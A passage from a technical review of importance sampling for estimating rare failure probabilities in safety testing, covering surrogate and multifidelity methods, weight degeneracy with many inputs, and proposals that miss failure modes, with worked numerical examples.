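The result is the probability of such a July under the diffusion model, which may differ from the probability in the climate simulator it imitates. A safety tester could use the method when the nominal distribution is a diffusion model of traffic, because the steered and unsteered paths then come from the same network and the tester does not have to compute the density of a scene. The same calculation works for a language model steered one word at a time. But a diffusion model trained separately on failures does not share a path with an ordinary nominal distribution.

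Generating the traffic can also be slow. *CrashDiffuser* (2026), which steers one car into another, takes about 15 seconds on a fast data-centre processor to plan each second of driving. At that rate, 100,000 ten-second runs would take nearly six months on one processor. *RiskFlow* (2026) reduces the time by generating a dangerous scene in one step.

Some robotics researchers also replace the simulator with a world model, a network that predicts what a robot will observe after each action. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven such models with conventional simulators and a real robot. Models that reproduced a policy's success rate did not necessarily reproduce how it failed or the conditions under which it began to fail. A proposal trained inside such a model may therefore concentrate on the wrong failures and waste runs in the original simulator.

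## Cutting simulation cost with surrogates and simpler models

If a simulator takes ten minutes per run, a tester with one machine can make about 430 runs in three days. That is almost enough for the best shifted proposal in the one-variable example, which needed 450 runs to estimate a failure probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 10 percent. But the tester has to find that proposal first. The cross-entropy method took three stages, which would take three weeks at 1,000 runs per stage. A neural network that needs 100,000 training runs would take almost two years.

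Testers therefore use a surrogate, an approximation of the simulator that takes less compute to run. Chaudhuri, Peherstorfer and Willcox distinguish three kinds in *Multifidelity Cross-Entropy Estimation of Conditional Value-at-Risk for Risk-Averse Design Optimization* (2020): statistical models fitted to earlier simulator runs, reduced models that solve the simulator's equations with far fewer unknowns, and models with simplified physics.

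### Replacing the simulator or guiding it

A tester can run the surrogate instead of the simulator on millions of cases and estimate the failure probability from its predictions. Any error in the surrogate's failure boundary then affects the estimate. Alternatively, the tester can use the surrogate only to shape the proposal, by fitting the proposal to the failures the surrogate predicts, then draw new cases from it and run the real simulator on those. The simulator determines which cases fail, and the weights depend only on the nominal and proposal densities, so the surrogate's error cannot bias the estimate.

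Suppose the system fails when a standard normal input exceeds 4, but the surrogate has a different threshold. The table shows the failure probability that unlimited runs of the surrogate alone would give. The last column applies to a tester who centres a normal proposal on the average of the surrogate's failures and uses the simulator to label the draws.

| Surrogate's boundary | Estimate from the surrogate alone | Error of that estimate | Simulator runs for 10 percent relative error |
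|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 43 times too high | 680 |
| 4 (correct) | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | none | 450 |
| 4.3 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 times too low | 490 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 110 times too low | 870 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 32,000 times too low | 4,400 |

More surrogate runs would not correct the estimates in the second column. When the simulator labels the draws, the same mistakes add simulation time instead of making the estimates wrong. A boundary at 4.3 adds about seven hours to the three days, and a boundary at 6 increases the total to a month.

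*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) describes a compromise in which the tester trusts the surrogate except near its predicted boundary. Suppose the surrogate's score is 4.3 − x, with failure below zero. For a chosen tolerance γ, the tester counts a score below −γ as a failure and a score above γ as safe, and runs the simulator on the cases in between. With γ = 0.3, the tester simulates every case with x from 4.0 to 4.6, so every label is correct. Only 23 percent of the draws from the proposal in the 4.3 row fall in that range, which cuts simulator runs from 490 to about 110.

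The tolerance must be at least as large as the surrogate's error, which the tester often does not know. With γ = 0.1, the rule would label everything between 4.0 and 4.2 as safe and miss more than half of the failure probability.

### Multifidelity importance sampling

Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues, in *Multifidelity importance sampling* (2016), developed a general method for using a surrogate to guide sampling. The tester runs the surrogate on n cases from the nominal distribution, fits a normal distribution or a mixture to the predicted failures, and runs the simulator on m cases drawn from the fitted distribution. They proved that the estimate is unbiased even without a guarantee that the surrogate is accurate, and reported speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over importance sampling that used only the simulator.

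The proof still needs the support condition, which a normal proposal satisfies because its density is never zero.

If a surrogate run takes time w₁ and a simulator run takes time w, then n surrogate runs and m simulator runs take n·w₁ + m·w in total. At a millisecond each, ten million surrogate runs take less than three hours. A surrogate with its boundary at 4.3 would find about 85 failures among them, enough to fit a normal distribution to one input. The 490 simulator runs that follow take 82 hours, which is still nearly all of the total time.

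Willcox (2018) applied the method to a damaged plate whose thickness, load and two damage parameters vary at random. The plate failed if it bent too far. The simulator solved for 300 unknowns, and one of the reduced models for only ten. The method used a million surrogate runs to build the proposal. Estimates from surrogates alone had a large bias, while the combined method was unbiased and up to 10,000 times faster than the simulator alone.

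Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox acknowledge in *Combining multiple surrogate models to accelerate failure probability estimation* (2017) that a poor surrogate can make the method slower than plain Monte Carlo. For a tester who has several surrogates and doesn't know which is best, they suggest fitting a proposal to each, drawing from an equal mixture of the proposals, and adding a correction based on control variates. With k surrogates, the variance is then at most k times what the best one would have given. For surrogates with boundaries at 4 and 6, the mixture needs at most 900 simulator runs, compared with 4,400 for the wrong surrogate alone.

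*Multifidelity probability estimation via fusion of estimators* (Kramer, Marques and colleagues, 2019) instead computes a separate estimate from each proposal and averages them with weights that minimise the variance. In a large simulation of a turbulent jet, this cut computing time by 65 percent at a similar relative error, a much smaller saving than on the plate.

When the surrogate is built from simulator runs, the tester has to decide when to stop improving it. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) treats this as a trade-off and finds that a deliberately rough surrogate can be the best choice. In the table, for example, moving the boundary from 6 to 5 saves about 3,500 simulator runs, but moving it from 4.3 to 4 saves only 40, so the second improvement is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 40 runs.

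### Starting the cross-entropy method with cheap models

The 2016 method finds the surrogate's failures by plain Monte Carlo. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁹, finding 100 failures requires about 10¹¹ surrogate runs, which would take more than three years at a millisecond each. *Multifidelity importance sampling methods for rare event simulation* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and colleagues, 2017) puts the practical limit for this approach at a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵.

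For rarer failures, the cross-entropy method runs first on the fastest model until it reaches the failure threshold. The resulting proposal is the starting point for the next fastest model, and so on up to the simulator. In the one-variable example, even the surrogate with its boundary at 3 gives a starting mean of 3.28, and 24 percent of draws from that proposal are real failures. The simulator then needs one stage instead of three, which saves two weeks at 1,000 runs per stage. The final estimate still comes from the simulator. The full account appeared in a journal in 2018.

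The main test was a heat-transfer problem with two random inputs and a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The five models solved the same equation on successively finer grids. Most stages ran on the coarse grids, and the total runtime fell almost a hundredfold. In a simulation of a reacting flow, with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁶, the number of stages on the full model fell from about five to one. For the fuel consumption of a drone, the surrogate interpolated between only 27 runs of the full model. It made finding the level that fuel consumption exceeds with probability 10⁻⁶ up to ten times faster.

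*Selecting Reduced Models in the Cross-Entropy Method* (2018) argues that this procedure does not guarantee less total computation than the standard method. The stages on the simpler models also take time, and the tester must run all of them before learning whether the result helps with the simulator. The paper's alternative chooses a model at each stage and requires every intermediate event to contain all the real failures.

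### Choosing simulator runs with a Gaussian process

If no simpler model exists, the tester can fit one to the simulator's results. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for an untested input, with a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near tested inputs and grows with distance from them.

In active learning, the tester uses these predictions to choose the next run. Suppose failure means a score below zero. An input with a predicted score of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 is almost certainly safe, so running it would add little. If the predicted score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is also 0.3, the input has a 16 percent chance of failing, and running it helps locate the boundary. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) trains a Gaussian process along the failure boundary, builds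 a proposal from it, and uses the simulator to label the final draws.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) criticises such two-stage schemes because the estimate cannot reuse the simulation runs that trained the surrogate. If training takes 200 runs from a budget of 430, only 230 remain for the estimate.

### A neural runway detector

The cross-entropy method has no intermediate thresholds to use when a system reports only pass or fail. Robert Moss, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed a method for such systems in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They use a Gaussian process to predict the probability of failure for every input from the results, and the predicted failure boundary is where this probability is one half.

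Each round adds three simulator runs. The first goes where the model is most uncertain, with emphasis at first on inputs that are likely in normal use. The second goes near the predicted boundary. The third is drawn from the nominal distribution restricted to the predicted failure region, which approximates the zero-variance proposal.

They tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera, as part of an automatic landing system. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and had a flight simulator render the corresponding image, because searching over pixels would have been impractical. The angle ranged from 1 to 7 degrees, with a nominal mean of 3 and standard deviation of 0.5. The distance ranged from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, with short distances the most likely.

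The 333 rounds, which used 999 simulator calls, produced 571 failures in several separate regions. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, and it had settled after just over 400 calls. Plain Monte Carlo would have produced about six failures in 999 calls, giving a relative error of 41 percent, and would need 17,000 calls to reduce that error to 10 percent.

The estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, however, comes from the surrogate. For a deterministic system, the method evaluates the Gaussian process on a grid of 500 by 500 points and adds up the nominal probability of the points that the process labels as failures. The surrogate's error therefore enters the estimate, and the true value for the runway detector is unknown. On three artificial problems that also had two inputs and whose answers were known, the method's estimates were within 1 percent of the true values after 999 calls. On two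 of these problems, the same Gaussian process fitted to evenly or randomly spread runs was off by 17 to 58 percent.

To get an unbiased estimate, a tester could have stopped training the surrogate after 400 calls and used the other 599 to label samples drawn from a proposal built on it. Moss and colleagues do weight real outcomes when the same input can pass on one run and fail on another.

### When surrogates fail

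A surrogate can be accurate over the input space as a whole and still give a bad estimate, because it can be wrong in the small part where failures occur. Moss and colleagues tested each of their three rules alone on a problem with two square failure regions, one less likely than the other, using 90 calls per trial. With boundary refinement alone, the surrogate labelled 96 percent of the input space correctly, but its estimate was off by 94 percent. Without exploration, the search can stay at the edge of one region and miss the other. Exploration alone gave an error of 4.4 percent, and all three rules together gave 3.6 percent.

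The same caution applies to simulators of different quality. *SimFusion* (2026), which combines a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity driving simulator, first checks how consistently the two agree on a scenario's outcome, because there is otherwise no sound basis for switching between them. For rare failures, the tester should measure this agreement among dangerous scenarios, because a surrogate that labels every scenario safe misses every failure but still agrees with the simulator on 99.997 percent of nominal cases if p is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

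Small failure regions are the most dangerous because a surrogate can miss them and still report little uncertainty. Suppose the system in the one-variable example also fails when the input lies between 1.000 and 1.001. This interval has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, nearly eight times that of all the failures above 4. Tests spaced 0.2 apart would have a 1 in 200 chance of hitting it. If they miss, the surrogate is fitted to safe results on both sides and predicts safety with little uncertainty, so active learning does not select more tests there. The compromise with a tolerance would not call the simulator there either. Labelling the final draws with the simulator keeps the estimate unbiased, but 490 draws from a proposal centred near 4.5 have only a 0.04 percent chance of including one from this interval. Any proposal can miss an undiscovered failure region, but a surrogate or simpler model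 can also make the resulting prediction look precise.

Jumps in the outcome cause a less severe error. Suppose a driving policy brakes in time when the gap to another car is above 10 metres and fails to brake below that, so the score drops from 3 to −1. A surrogate that draws a straight line between tests at 9 and 11 metres puts the failure boundary at 9.5 metres and wrongly counts gaps between 9.5 and 10 metres as safe. More tests near the predicted boundary would correct this. A tester can also model whether the policy fails instead of its score, for example with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates failures from safe cases without assuming a smooth score.

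The number of inputs is harder to work around. The drone's surrogate used three values for each of three inputs, which took 27 runs. The same grid over ten inputs would take 59,049 runs, or more than a year at ten minutes each. The grid used for the runway estimate has 250,000 points for two inputs and would have 125 million for three.

Recent methods avoid modelling the whole space. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) refines the surrogate only where the current proposal draws its cases, following the proposal as it approaches failure. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) looks for the few combinations of inputs that most affect the result. It fits a Gaussian process to all the inputs, uses the slopes of its predictions to find the directions in which the result changes most, and rotates the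 coordinates to match. It repeats these steps until the directions stop changing. The method needs no gradients from the simulator, but it saves runs only if a few directions account for most of the variation.

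## Why the weights degenerate in high dimensions

Having many inputs increases the computation needed to fit a surrogate, and it can also make importance sampling unreliable. The weight of a test case is a product with one factor for each input that the proposal alters. Even if each factor varies only a little, the product of several hundred varies greatly, and a few draws end up with nearly all the weight, a problem statisticians call weight degeneracy.

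### How small mismatches multiply

Suppose that d independent inputs have standard normal nominal distributions and that the proposal gives each a standard deviation of 1.2. For one input, the weight is

w(x) = 1.2 · exp(−0.153x²),

which never exceeds 1.2. Its average under the proposal is 1. For a proposal with standard deviation s, its average square is s²/√(2s² − 1), a special case of a formula for any two normal distributions in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020). With s = 1.2 this is 1.0502, so d independent inputs give a mean squared weight of 1.0502 to the power d.

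The system that fails when one input exceeds 4 shows the effect on a failure probability once we add inputs that have no influence on whether it fails. The proposal still centres the first input on 4, and it widens the distributions of all the others.

| Irrelevant inputs | Mean squared weight from them | Runs for 10 percent relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 451 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 800 |
| 100 | 134 | 74,000 |
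| 1,000 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

Plain Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million runs whatever the number of irrelevant inputs, so it becomes the better method at about 177 of them.

With 1,000 irrelevant inputs and 10,000 draws, the weights from those inputs should average 1 but typically average around 10⁻⁵, and the estimated failure probability is too low by a similar factor. A single draw usually holds more than half of the total weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang cite earlier work showing that the largest weight's share of the total tends to 1 unless the number of draws grows exponentially with the dimension.

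A proposal that is too narrow does more damage than one that is too wide. With 100 inputs, a proposal standard deviation of 0.8 gives a mean squared weight of 180 million. Below 0.71, the mean squared weight is infinite even with one input.

### Why a shift in one direction is different

If the proposal keeps every standard deviation at 1 and moves the mean by a vector θ, the mean squared weight is exp(|θ|²). This depends on the length of the shift but not on the number of inputs, because each unaltered input contributes a factor of 1. If the failure boundary is flat, the proposal centred on a design point at distance 4 therefore needs 451 runs whether the system has one input or 4,000. This is why Li and colleagues could quadruple the number of inputs in their wave problem with almost no change in the errors.

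The weights degenerate when the proposal doesn't match the distribution of failures, and each additional input is another place where the two can differ. Suppose a tester fits the mean of every input to 100 equally weighted elite runs. Each fitted mean will typically be off by about 0.1, which is harmless for one input. Over 1,000 irrelevant inputs, the squared errors add up to about 10, and the number of runs needed rises by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000.

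Simulations that run through time easily reach such numbers. *Rare Event Simulation* discusses structures under random shaking, where the discrete-time history of the input is high-dimensional. A 50-second driving run with a random disturbance every tenth of a second has 500 inputs. Raising the standard deviation to 1.2 at every step gives a mean squared weight of 4.4 × 10¹⁰. Halving the time step doubles the number of inputs, so widening every disturbance then squares this figure. At the original time step, widening only the 20 disturbances in the two seconds before a conflict gives a mean squared weight of 2.7.

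The weights of discrete events multiply in the same way. If another driver brakes hard with probability 0.01 each second and the proposal raises this to 0.05, the mean squared weight is 27 after 100 seconds and 2.4 × 10¹⁴ after 1,000. The tokens that a language model generates are also a sequence of discrete events.

### How many draws are enough

The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis puts the required number of draws near exp(D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the zero-variance proposal h to the proposal g. Let L be the logarithm of h(x)/g(x) for a failure x as it occurs in normal use, so that D is the average of L, and write p̂ for the estimate. With n = exp(D + t) draws, for any t ≥ 0,

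average of |p̂/p − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√P(L > D + t/2).

With n = exp(D − t) draws, for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(p̂/p ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P(L ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The argument is simplest when L is almost always close to D. Nearly all of p then comes from failures that are about exp(D) times as likely under h as under g. Their total probability under h is close to 1, so under g it is about exp(−D). A sample much smaller than exp(D) will probably contain none of these failures and give an estimate that is far too low. If the sample is much larger than exp(D), it will contain many of them, each adding about p · exp(D)/n to the estimate, and their sum will be close to p.

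The bounds allow for variation in L. The upper bound sets aside the failures whose ratio h/g exceeds exp(D + t/2). The remaining contributions, divided by p, have a variance of at most exp(D + t/2)/n = exp(−t/2), whose square root is the first term. The second term covers the failures set aside. For the lower bound, failures with a ratio above exp(D − t/2) have a probability of at most exp(−D + t/2) under g, so a sample of exp(D − t) draws contains one with a probability of at most exp(−t/2). If it contains none, the estimate can reach p only if the other failures contribute far more than they do on average.

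For standard deviations of 1.2, D is 0.0295 per irrelevant input. With 100 such inputs, exp(D) is 19, compared with a mean squared weight of 134. With 1,000, exp(D) is 7 × 10¹², compared with 1.9 × 10²¹. The variance overstates the number of draws needed because draws too rare to matter in most samples dominate the mean squared weight. The theorem is also imprecise. With 1,000 inputs, L has a standard deviation of 6.8, which corresponds to a factor of about 900 in either direction, but even the lower end of that range is several billion draws.

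*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a simpler argument for the lower limit. The weights of n draws are most unequal when one draw holds all the weight, and the divergence between those weights and equal ones is ln n. A sample therefore can't represent a target whose divergence from the proposal is much larger than ln n. For 10,000 draws the limit is 9.2, and with standard deviations of 1.2 the divergence exceeds it once there are more than about 310 inputs.

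### Where high-dimensional draws land

In d dimensions, the squared distance of a standard normal draw from the origin averages d, and its relative variation shrinks as d grows. With 1,000 inputs, 95 percent of nominal draws lie in a shell between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, used this geometry to explain why importance sampling generally fails with many inputs. According to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, they call this shell the Important Ring. Draws with a standard deviation of 1.2 lie mostly between 36.3 and 39.6, so almost none land in the nominal shell. By contrast, moving the mean by 4 in one direction raises the typical distance only from 31.6 to 31.9.

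Au and Beck had identified the conditions for success five years earlier in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (2003). They found that proposals centred on design points remain usable if their covariance matrices stay close to the identity matrix, the nominal covariance, but that proposals built from failures drawn in an earlier simulation are generally not usable.

The shift formula suggests why. A randomly drawn failure with 99 irrelevant inputs has ordinary random values in all of them, and their squares add up to about 99. Centring a normal proposal on that failure multiplies the mean squared weight by about exp(99), or 10⁴³. With nine irrelevant inputs, the factor is only about 8,000. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, in which the irrelevant disturbances are near zero, so it partly avoids the problem when it works well.

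The design point is an unusual failure, because it may lie at distance 4, whereas typical failures with 1,000 inputs lie at about 32. If the boundary is nearly flat, the design point still gives the right direction. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* warns that the first-order method may work well in many such problems but provides no measure of its own accuracy. Suppose a system fails when its first input exceeds 4 plus 0.001 times the sum of the squares of the other 999. The boundary looks almost flat at the design point, with a curvature of 0.002 in each direction. But the sum of squares is close to 999 in nearly every run, so the first input has to exceed about 5. The first-order estimate is about 100 times too high. A proposal centred on the design point still works here, and needs about 1,160 runs for a relative error of 10 percent.

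Katafygiotis and Zuev doubt that the design point matters in strongly nonlinear problems. For example, a system might fail when the total energy of its 1,000 disturbances (the sum of their squares) exceeds 1,190, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Every point at distance 34.5 from the origin is an equally likely failure, so centring the proposal on one of them would be useless. Widening every input to a standard deviation of 1.09 needs only about 500 runs. Altering all 1,000 inputs is right here because the failures differ from ordinary runs in all of them. But a tester would have to know this beforehand, and Katafygiotis and Zuev conclude that choosing a suitable fixed proposal is practically impossible for general nonlinear problems with many inputs.

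### Learning a covariance from weighted draws

The cross-entropy method tries to learn the proposal instead, but with many inputs the fit is inaccurate even before the final estimate begins. A normal proposal over 100 inputs has 100 means and 5,050 distinct variances and covariances. The first stage draws from the nominal distribution, so all the weights are equal. If 1,000 of 10,000 draws are elite and failure depends on one direction, the true variance in the other 99 directions is 1, but by a standard result on random matrices, the smallest fitted variance among them is about 0.47. Because this is below one half, the weights in the next stage already have infinite variance.

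Beh, Morio and Simatos proved that when the draws have unequal weights, the fitted covariance is accurate if n/d grows faster than the largest scaled weight in the sample, and inaccurate if it grows more slowly. A scaled weight is a draw's weight divided by the probability of the event. A single draw can cause the inaccuracy. A draw x with scaled weight ℓ adds ℓ|x|²/n to the fitted variance in its own direction. Since |x|² is about d, this is about ℓd/n, which distorts the matrix unless it is small.

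The largest weight grows with the sample size, so the number of draws has to grow faster than the number of inputs, d. If λ is the smallest variance of the current proposal, it is sufficient, and in some cases necessary, for the sample size to grow faster than d to the power 1/λ. This threshold is d² for λ = 0.5 and d⁴ for λ = 0.25. A narrow proposal may resemble the failures more closely, but it makes the next covariance harder to learn.

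The theorem assumes that failure depends on a limited number of combinations of inputs, and that the probability p of the event stays above a fixed positive value as d grows. Beh, Morio and Simatos call the second assumption crucial and describe the behaviour when p tends to zero as essentially unknown. This assumption fits the early stages, where the intermediate event has a probability of perhaps 0.1, better than the last ones.

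In the simplest experiment, a system with 100 inputs failed when the sum of the inputs, divided by 10, exceeded 5. The failure probability was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Each of the 200 repetitions used 10,000 draws to learn each proposal and 2,000 for the final estimate. Most repetitions of the standard cross-entropy method diverged after the third stage.

A modified version worked satisfactorily. It fits all the means but updates the variance only along the direction of the fitted mean, leaving it at 1 in every perpendicular direction. This reduces the fitted parameters from 5,150 to 101. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* had already proposed using this direction, which can be computed without gradients.

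Reducing the number of parameters was not enough. Another version also updated one variance, but in the direction where the fitted variance was smallest, and its estimates were very poor. A direction can have the smallest fitted variance by chance, so this rule is vulnerable to noise. The mean direction also did best in two tests with 334 inputs, although a problem with a quadratic boundary remained difficult. With the smoothed, improved cross-entropy method, the two directions performed about equally well in the linear test. Across the experiments, the version whose smallest variance stayed larger generally did better.

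### Remedies and their price

The projection works because a problem can have many inputs but few directions that matter. Uribe and colleagues note that within the cross-entropy method, existing families designed for high dimensions handle only about 100 inputs. They look for the important directions using a connection with Bayesian inverse problems, where data often inform only a few combinations of unknowns. Their proposal differs from the nominal distribution only along those directions. Chiron, Genest and colleagues (2023) handle several hundred inputs by choosing separate proposals for distance and direction, which takes little computation when gradients are available. All these methods can fail if the system's failures depend on many directions, or if the early runs identify the wrong ones.

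A simpler approach is to alter fewer variables, as Feng and colleagues did in highway traffic by changing only one or two manoeuvres in a typical test. The unaltered variables then rarely take the values that contribute to failure, so the estimate needs more runs. In the earlier example with a detection distance and a stopping distance, shifting both needs 451 runs for a relative error of 10 percent, while shifting only the detection distance, by the best possible amount, needs about 51,000. Plain Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million, so shifting one variable would still be worthwhile if the alternative were a poor fit to hundreds of inputs.

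Tempering replaces one large change of distribution with a series of small ones. Sanz-Alonso mentions it as an alternative to enlarging the sample. For 1,000 inputs, going from a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1 in ten equal steps gives a mean squared weight of 1.9 per step. The squared relative errors of the steps add instead of multiplying, so a relative error of 10 percent takes 900 draws per step, or 9,000 in total, compared with 1.9 × 10²³ draws for a single step.

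This calculation assumes that the tester can draw directly from every intermediate distribution. When those distributions depend on the severity score, the tester has to modify existing cases by trial and error, running the simulator each time, as in neural bridge sampling. *Relaxation-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* combines tempering with subset simulation for problems with few inputs. For problems with many inputs, it samples on spheres and rescales, and its examples include a structure with 1,000 random inputs.

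Splitting methods, including subset simulation, avoid importance weights. Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, found that procedures that do well with few inputs may become impractical with many, but that some kinds of Monte Carlo simulation remain practical. How well splitting works still depends on how it modifies the copied cases. If it changes all 1,000 inputs at once by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the new case almost always lies outside the nominal shell, and the standard acceptance rule rejects it. Katafygiotis and Zuev explain that Au and Beck's modified rule overcomes this problem. It accepts or rejects the change to each input separately, then checks whether the whole case still passes the current severity threshold. With the same step size, it accepts about 84 percent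 of the individual changes, however many inputs there are.

Splitting needs more runs than a good proposal. For p = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, a tester might keep the most severe tenth of the runs in each of four stages and count failures in a fifth stage. If all the cases were independent, a relative error of 10 percent would take about 19,000 runs, compared with 451 for the shifted proposal. The real number is higher because the cases are modified copies of one another. If the few cases kept at an early stage all lead towards the same failure mode, the cases derived from them may never reach another.

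## Failure modes that the proposal misses

A proposal centred on one failure mode can miss another even when the system has a single input. Suppose the system that fails when a standard normal input exceeds 4 also fails when that input is below −4.2. The upper region has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower one 1.33 × 10⁻⁵, so the total failure probability p is 4.50 × 10⁻⁵. The tester knows only about the upper region and draws 10,000 cases from a normal distribution centred on 4.

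Each draw falls below −4.2 with probability 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the sample almost certainly contains no failure from the lower region. The estimate will be close to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, with a calculated relative error of 2 percent and a typical 95 percent confidence interval of 3.04 to 3.30 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate is 30 percent too low, and the interval excludes the true value. Repeating the experiment with new random numbers gives nearly the same result.

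The estimator is still unbiased because rare, very large overestimates offset the shortfall in all the other estimates. A draw just below −4.2 has a weight of exp(8 + 16.8), or about 5.9 × 10¹⁰, so a sample of 10,000 that contained one would give an estimated failure probability of almost six million. These overestimates also dominate the variance. The lower region adds exp(16) times the probability that a normal variable centred on −4 falls below −4.2, or 3.7 million per draw. The variance of plain Monte Carlo is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per draw, so the shifted proposal needs about 80 billion times as many draws for the same true relative error.

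### The counterexamples of Glasserman and Wang

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that a shift chosen for the most likely failure can perform worse than no shift. As the event becomes rarer, the variance can fall more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo, or even rise, and it can also be infinite. In all their examples, the event can happen in more than one way. Dieker and Mandjes (2005), in *On asymptotically efficient simulation of large deviation probabilities*, note that these examples are variations on two standard problems, a running total crossing a level and an average exceeding a threshold.

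The normal example reproduces the first two effects when the system fails above a or below −ka, with k greater than 1, and the proposal is centred on a. The lower region then adds exp(a²) · Q((k − 1)a) to the variance. For large a, this term behaves like exp(a²[1 − (k − 1)²/2]).

| k | Variance as a rises |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2.41 | grows |
| 2.41 to 2.73 | shrinks, but more slowly than with plain Monte Carlo |
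| 2.73 to 3 | shrinks faster than with plain Monte Carlo, but not fast enough for logarithmic efficiency |
| 3 or more | shrinks fast enough for logarithmic efficiency |

In the worked example, k is 1.05. Moving the thresholds out to 6 and −6.3 lowers p to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ and raises the variance from 3.7 million to 1.6 × 10¹⁵. The variance becomes infinite only if the lower tail is heavier than in this example. If the nominal density falls like exp(x/2) as x decreases, and the tester tilts it upwards by exp(0.9x), the weights grow faster than the density falls, so the variance is infinite.

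Glasserman and Wang's remedy was to give explicit weight to the less likely routes. *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) addressed the problem with mixtures of exponentially tilted distributions. In the worked example, an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on 4 and −4.2 needs only about 550 draws for a relative error of 10 percent, but a tester can build this mixture only after discovering the lower region.

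Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that the error is also hard to notice. For any k below 3, if the sample size grows only polynomially with a, the estimate will very probably settle near the probability of the upper region alone, and the relative error calculated from the sample will look small. They found the same pattern in a test with two inputs and two design points. Estimates from the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution were consistently about 50 percent too low, though their calculated relative error was usually below 5 percent. Estimates from adaptive multilevel splitting were 30 to 40 percent too low.

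### Probabilistic efficiency

Bai and colleagues use the same mathematics to reach the more reassuring conclusion that a large variance does little harm if the neglected modes have little probability under p, as with the wet cut-ins in the earlier example.

In their definition, α is a tolerance, such as 5 percent, and δ is the smallest number for which the estimate misses p by more than δp with probability at most α. An estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if, for every α, δ tends to zero as p does, with a sample size that grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. It is weakly probabilistically efficient if δ only stays below 1 in the limit, which guarantees little more than the right order of magnitude.

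To show when a proposal qualifies, they split p into a main part p₁ and a neglected part p₂. Let s be the relative error of one draw when estimating p₁ alone, and q₂ the probability that a draw lands in the neglected part. Then

δ ≤ √(s² / (n(α − nq₂))) + p₂/p.

The probability that any of the n draws lands in the neglected part is at most nq₂. If none does, the experiment estimates p₁, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the error. The last term of the bound is the share of p that the estimate leaves out. In the worked example, s² is 4.51 and nq₂ is negligible, so with 10,000 draws and α = 5 percent the bound is 0.095 + 0.296, or 39 percent, and more draws would reduce only the first term.

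The missing share approaches zero as failures become rarer, which is why the shifted proposal counts as strongly efficient. With thresholds of 8 and −8.4, the share is 3.5 percent, but the failure probability p is then 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, far below the probabilities that most safety testers estimate.

Bai and colleagues compared proposals that use one design point with proposals that use many on three problems. The first, taken from Glasserman and Wang, is to estimate how often a sum of random terms ends far above or far below its mean. The second is a ten-step random walk that fails if it reaches a set height at any step. The third is a small neural network that fails if random noise on the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit makes it misread the digit. The table shows how often a nominal 95 percent interval from 10,000 draws contained an accurate reference value. The third column gives the share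 of the failure probability p that lies on the near side of the tangent plane at the most likely failure, where the weights have no useful upper bound.

| Problem | Failure probability | Share of p on the near side | Coverage, one design point | Coverage, many design points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 30 terms | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0002% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Random walk, larger steps | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 25% | 92.4% | 86.1% |
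| Random walk, smaller steps | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 15% | 89.5% | 96.4% |
| Digit, stronger noise | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22% | 87.7% | 95.1% |
| Digit, weaker noise | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 87.4% | 93.3% |

Using one design point worked nearly as well as using many, and it also gave narrower intervals for the smaller steps of the random walk. However, none of these proposals missed a substantial mode. In the sum problem, the failures left out were negligible. In the other two problems, roughly one draw in 100 from the shifted distribution still landed among the neighbouring failures.

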